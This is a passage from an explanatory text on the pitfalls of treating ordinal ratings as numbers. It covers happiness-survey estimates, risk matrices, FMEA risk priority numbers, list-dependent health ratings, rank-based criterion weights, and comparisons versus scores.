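Even the 25% overstates the threat to the papers' conclusions. About four fifths of the estimates are for background variables that don't appear in the papers, and many are so close to zero that their sign was already uncertain. Among the estimates that are discussed in the papers and significant at the 5% level, almost none change sign at realistic levels of unevenness. An estimate also counts as reversible if any set of labels within the limit reverses it, even if people don't space the answers that way.

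Statistical significance is less secure. About 85% of the estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance when the gaps between ranks are unequal to a realistic degree. Of the estimates with p-values below 0.001, 95% stay significant at the 5% level under any numbering that preserves the order of the ranks.

Treating ranks as amounts does the most harm to comparisons of size. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, unemployment lowers life evaluation and income raises it, whatever numbers are assigned to the ranked answers. If the gaps between answers are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the gaps have an unevenness of 0.20, that amount can be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Governments that use happiness surveys to put a price on public projects need this kind of ratio.

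Estimates based on happiness scales are no easier to reverse than those based on other scales. Among estimates published in the top five economics journals, 41% of those for wellbeing can be reversed by some relabelling of the scale that keeps the answers in order, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high risk. Organisations use these grids to decide which hazards to deal with first.

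Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks get the highest frequency rating. The first has negligible severity, so its risk is medium. The second has at least marginal severity, so its risk is high. But the first machine leaks 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, over five times as much as the second.

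In 2008 Cox showed that a risk matrix, which rates hazards by ranked categories of frequency and severity, can do worse than picking at random if the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose we measure frequency and severity from 0 to 1, count values above 0.5 as high, and define risk as frequency times severity. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both values are low and as medium risk if only one is high. If every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125. A decision maker who uses the matrix to choose the greater risk between a medium hazard and a low one will therefore always choose wrong, while picking at random would be right half the time.

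| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125. A manager who dealt with the medium-rated hazards first would always be dealing with smaller risks before larger ones.

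*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium had a larger risk than any it rated low. But the low rating covered very different risks, ranging from 0.003 to 3.

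The infections left the middle of the matrix empty, so Vatanpour and colleagues invented four hazards to fit the pattern in the data. Two of these were rated medium even though their risks, 0.21 and 0.50, were lower than the risk of 3 for the TT virus, which was rated low. They conclude that Cox's problem is real but had limited practical scope here, and that organisations should use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

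This is a weak test because the data covered only 12 infections and the researchers had to assign the severity numbers themselves, from 10 for the mildest category to 100,000 for the worst. Different numbers would have given different risks. The leaks are a clearer example because fuel was measured in pounds, which form a ratio scale.

### Multiplying three ratings

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to decide which possible faults to fix first. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

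| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 14 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 12 |

Y has the higher product, so the engineers would fix it first. But suppose each extra point on any of the three scales means a tenfold increase in harm, in frequency or in the chance of missing the fault. The expected harm is then proportional to 10 to the power of the sum of the ratings, and X is 100 times as bad as Y. On scales like these, engineers should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. Krisper notes that a standard method for car safety adds its three ratings, which are roughly logarithmic.

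Multiplying the ratings can also misstate improvements. Suppose an occurrence rating of 10 means that one part in 10 fails, 9 means one in 20, 2 means one in a million and 1 means none. Suppose also that two faults each have a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 5.

| Change in occurrence | Change in product | Failures prevented per million parts |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 | 400 to 360 | 50,000 |
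| From 2 to 1 | 80 to 40 | 1 |

Each change lowers the product by 40, but the first prevents 50,000 times as many failures.

Very different faults can also get the same product. Twenty-four combinations of ratings give 60, including a severity of 10 with ratings of 6 and 1, and a severity of 3 with ratings of 4 and 5. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a document on checking radiotherapy plans, uses this kind of analysis but warns that a larger product need not mean a higher risk, especially when severity is high and occurrence is low. It also points out that averaging several people's ratings isn't justified if the numbers don't correspond to well-defined intervals.

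### Ratings that depend on the list

Even when analysts ask people for amounts, the numbers they get can behave partly like ranks. In *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) asked 80 Swedish and 92 Dutch students to place six states of health on a line from 0 for immediate death to 100 for full health. They told the students to make the gaps match how strongly they preferred one state to another. If the ratings measure strength of preference, a state's position shouldn't depend on which other states are on the list.

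Everyone rated the same four states, A to D, which described different degrees of back pain and rheumatism. One group also rated two states mostly close to B, one of them better than B. The other group also rated two states, both worse than B. Three states on the first group's list were therefore better than B, compared with two on the second group's. The table gives average ratings for three of the states, with full health as 1.

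| State | Group with three states better than B | Group with two states better than B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.41 |

B's rating differed by 0.10, which was significant in both countries. The ratings of A, C and D, which kept the same places on both lists, didn't differ significantly. The two groups of students again gave similar answers to standard-gamble questions about B, so their preferences probably didn't cause the gap in its ratings.

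The pattern fits a tendency to spread the states over the whole line. If students had spaced six states evenly between death and full health, moving B up one place would have raised its rating by 1/7, or 0.14. The actual change was about two thirds of that.

Changing which other states are on the list affects the improvements more than it affects B itself. In the first group, going from D to B and going from B to A each gain about 0.22. In the second, going from D to B gains 0.30 and going from B to A gains only 0.12. A health service could therefore conclude from the first group that the two treatments are equally beneficial, and from the second that the treatment taking patients from D to B is two and a half times as beneficial as the other.

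An earlier study by Kaplan and Ernst found no significant effect of this kind. But each group had only 17 people, and Bleichrodt and Johannesson calculate that the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. They suggest that rating scales may be useful only when people rate each state by itself. That would remove the method's main practical advantage, that people can rate many states quickly.

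### Stevens's rule and its critics

Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, researchers should not calculate means or standard deviations from ordinal data. He also admitted in 1946 that doing so often "leads to fruitful results".

The psychometrician Frederic Lord made fun of the rule in 1953 with a story about a university that sells numbers for football shirts from a machine. The first-year students complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician compares the average of their numbers with the average in the machine and finds that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A professor objects that football numbers are only names, so nobody may average them. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

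The statistician is right about this question. The students want to know whether the machine gave them unusually low numbers, which is a question about the numbers themselves. Nobody is using the average to claim that first-year students are worse at football. Suppes and Zinnes's test allows this use of the average because the test applies to whole statements.

Velleman and Wilkinson defended Lord and added an example from a party where guests received tickets numbered in order of arrival. When the organisers drew ticket 126 in a raffle, one guest used the number as a name to check whether she had won. She then used it as a count, remarking that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. A guest with ticket 56 used it as a rank and realised that he had come too early to win. The scale type depended on the question and on what the guests knew about the tickets. A rule that assigned the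 numbers a single scale type and banned certain statistics on that basis would have ruled out a sensible inference.

This defence doesn't justify every average. The council can say that East's average answer is 2.7 and South's is 2.45 when the answers count as 1 to 4. To say that East's residents are more satisfied on average, it needs evidence about the gaps between the answers. Averages can also be useful for prediction. The test of a formula that predicts which bridges people will use is how often it is right, so the formula works equally well whether or not its inputs have equal steps.

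### Weights from a ranking of criteria

Another defence is that a decision maker may not need precise numbers to find the best option. To set swing weights, people must judge how large each improvement is. Ranking the improvements is easier, and an analyst can turn that ranking into weights by averaging all the sets of weights that fit it.

With three criteria, the weights must add up to 1 and fall from first to third. The most extreme possibilities are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Averaging these gives about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which analysts call rank order centroid weights. In general, with N criteria, the weight of the criterion in place i is

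wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

For example, the councillors' swing weights for the timber, steel and stone bridges were 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for load and 0.2 for appearance. After the builder cut the price of the stone bridge, the weights became 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so load now ranked first and cost second.

| Bridge | Before, full weights | Before, rank weights | After, full weights | After, rank weights |
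|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 62 | 67.8 | 49.3 | 34.4 |
| Steel | 55 | 58.3 | 40 | 61.1 |
| Stone | 42.5 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 56.9 |

Before the price cut, the rank weights give the same order as the full weights. Afterwards they put steel first, although it is the worst of the three under the full weights. The ranking puts load first but doesn't show that load is only slightly ahead of cost, and the formula gives load more than twice the weight of cost.

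Danielson and Ekenberg (2015), in *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making*, simulated 1.6 million decisions to see how often such mistakes occur. They generated random "true" weights and scores for 3 to 12 criteria and 3 to 12 options. They then applied each method using only the information it would normally have, and checked whether it identified the best option.

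| Size of problem | Ranks only | Ranks with rough strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 criteria, 3 options | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| 6 criteria, 6 options | 81.4% | 88.0% |
| 12 criteria, 12 options | 77.6% | 82.7% |

The last column shows CAR, the paper's own method, in which people also say how many steps apart neighbouring items in the ranking are. On average, CAR raised the success rate from about 81% to 87%, removing roughly a third of the errors.

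Ranks alone do far better than guessing, which would find the best of 12 options only 8% of the time. But choosing a different option in about one case in five is a substantial loss. Some of the errors probably come from the options' scores, which the simulation also reconstructed from rankings. Danielson and Ekenberg (2022), in *Comparing Cardinal and Ordinal Ranking in MCDM Methods*, found that weights are much less sensitive than scores to the loss of cardinal information. An analyst with limited time should therefore spend more of it measuring improvements within each criterion than refining the weights.

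The success rates also depend on how the simulation generates its true weights. Centroid weights do best when every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, and worse when the true weights tend to be similar. Danielson and Ekenberg used an equal mixture of these two distributions, since nobody knows which is closer to real preferences. The rates also count every wrong choice equally, whether the chosen option is almost as good as the best or much worse.

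### Comparisons and scores as ways of collecting data

A score contains more information than a comparison, because anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score*, tested whether analysts should therefore always ask for scores. In seven online experiments with 100 people each, they randomly assigned some people to give a number for each item and others to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes.

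| Task | Errors in comparisons | Errors in scores | Time for comparisons | Time for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
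| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The slogans and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the percentages show how often people disagreed with one another. Comparisons were more accurate and faster in all seven tasks. The argument that scores must be at least as good as comparisons assumes that people compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, the two methods would produce similar errors.

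Fewer mistakes per answer do not guarantee better estimates of the amounts, because each comparison contains so little information. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the errors mathematically. Suppose people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, and the errors in the scores have standard deviation σ_c. Each item gets n/d scores, so the expected squared error of its average is

dσ_c²/n

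For comparisons, they use Thurstone's model, in which a person picks the item with the higher value after random errors. If σ_o is the standard deviation of the error in a comparison, the best possible method has an expected squared error, in the worst case, between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n

Here κ is the probability that a person picks the better of two items multiplied by the probability that they pick the worse, when the items are as far apart as the model allows. κ can't be more than 1/4.

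Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons are guaranteed to be more accurate if the noise in scores (σ_c) is more than √5/κ times the noise in comparisons (σ_o). Since κ is at most 1/4, scores must be at least nine times as noisy. Scores are guaranteed to be more accurate only if their noise is less than about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Most real cases fall between these thresholds, where the bounds don't determine which method is better. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers. When they fitted both models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates in tasks where people made few enough comparison mistakes.

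The accuracy of an answer is separate from what its scale can express. The error rates in the table count only mistakes about order, so someone who doubled every distance between cities would make no errors. As with choice frequencies, comparisons that always come out the same way don't show the size of a difference. As comparisons become perfectly accurate, κ approaches zero and the upper bound on the error grows without limit, even though the order is certain.
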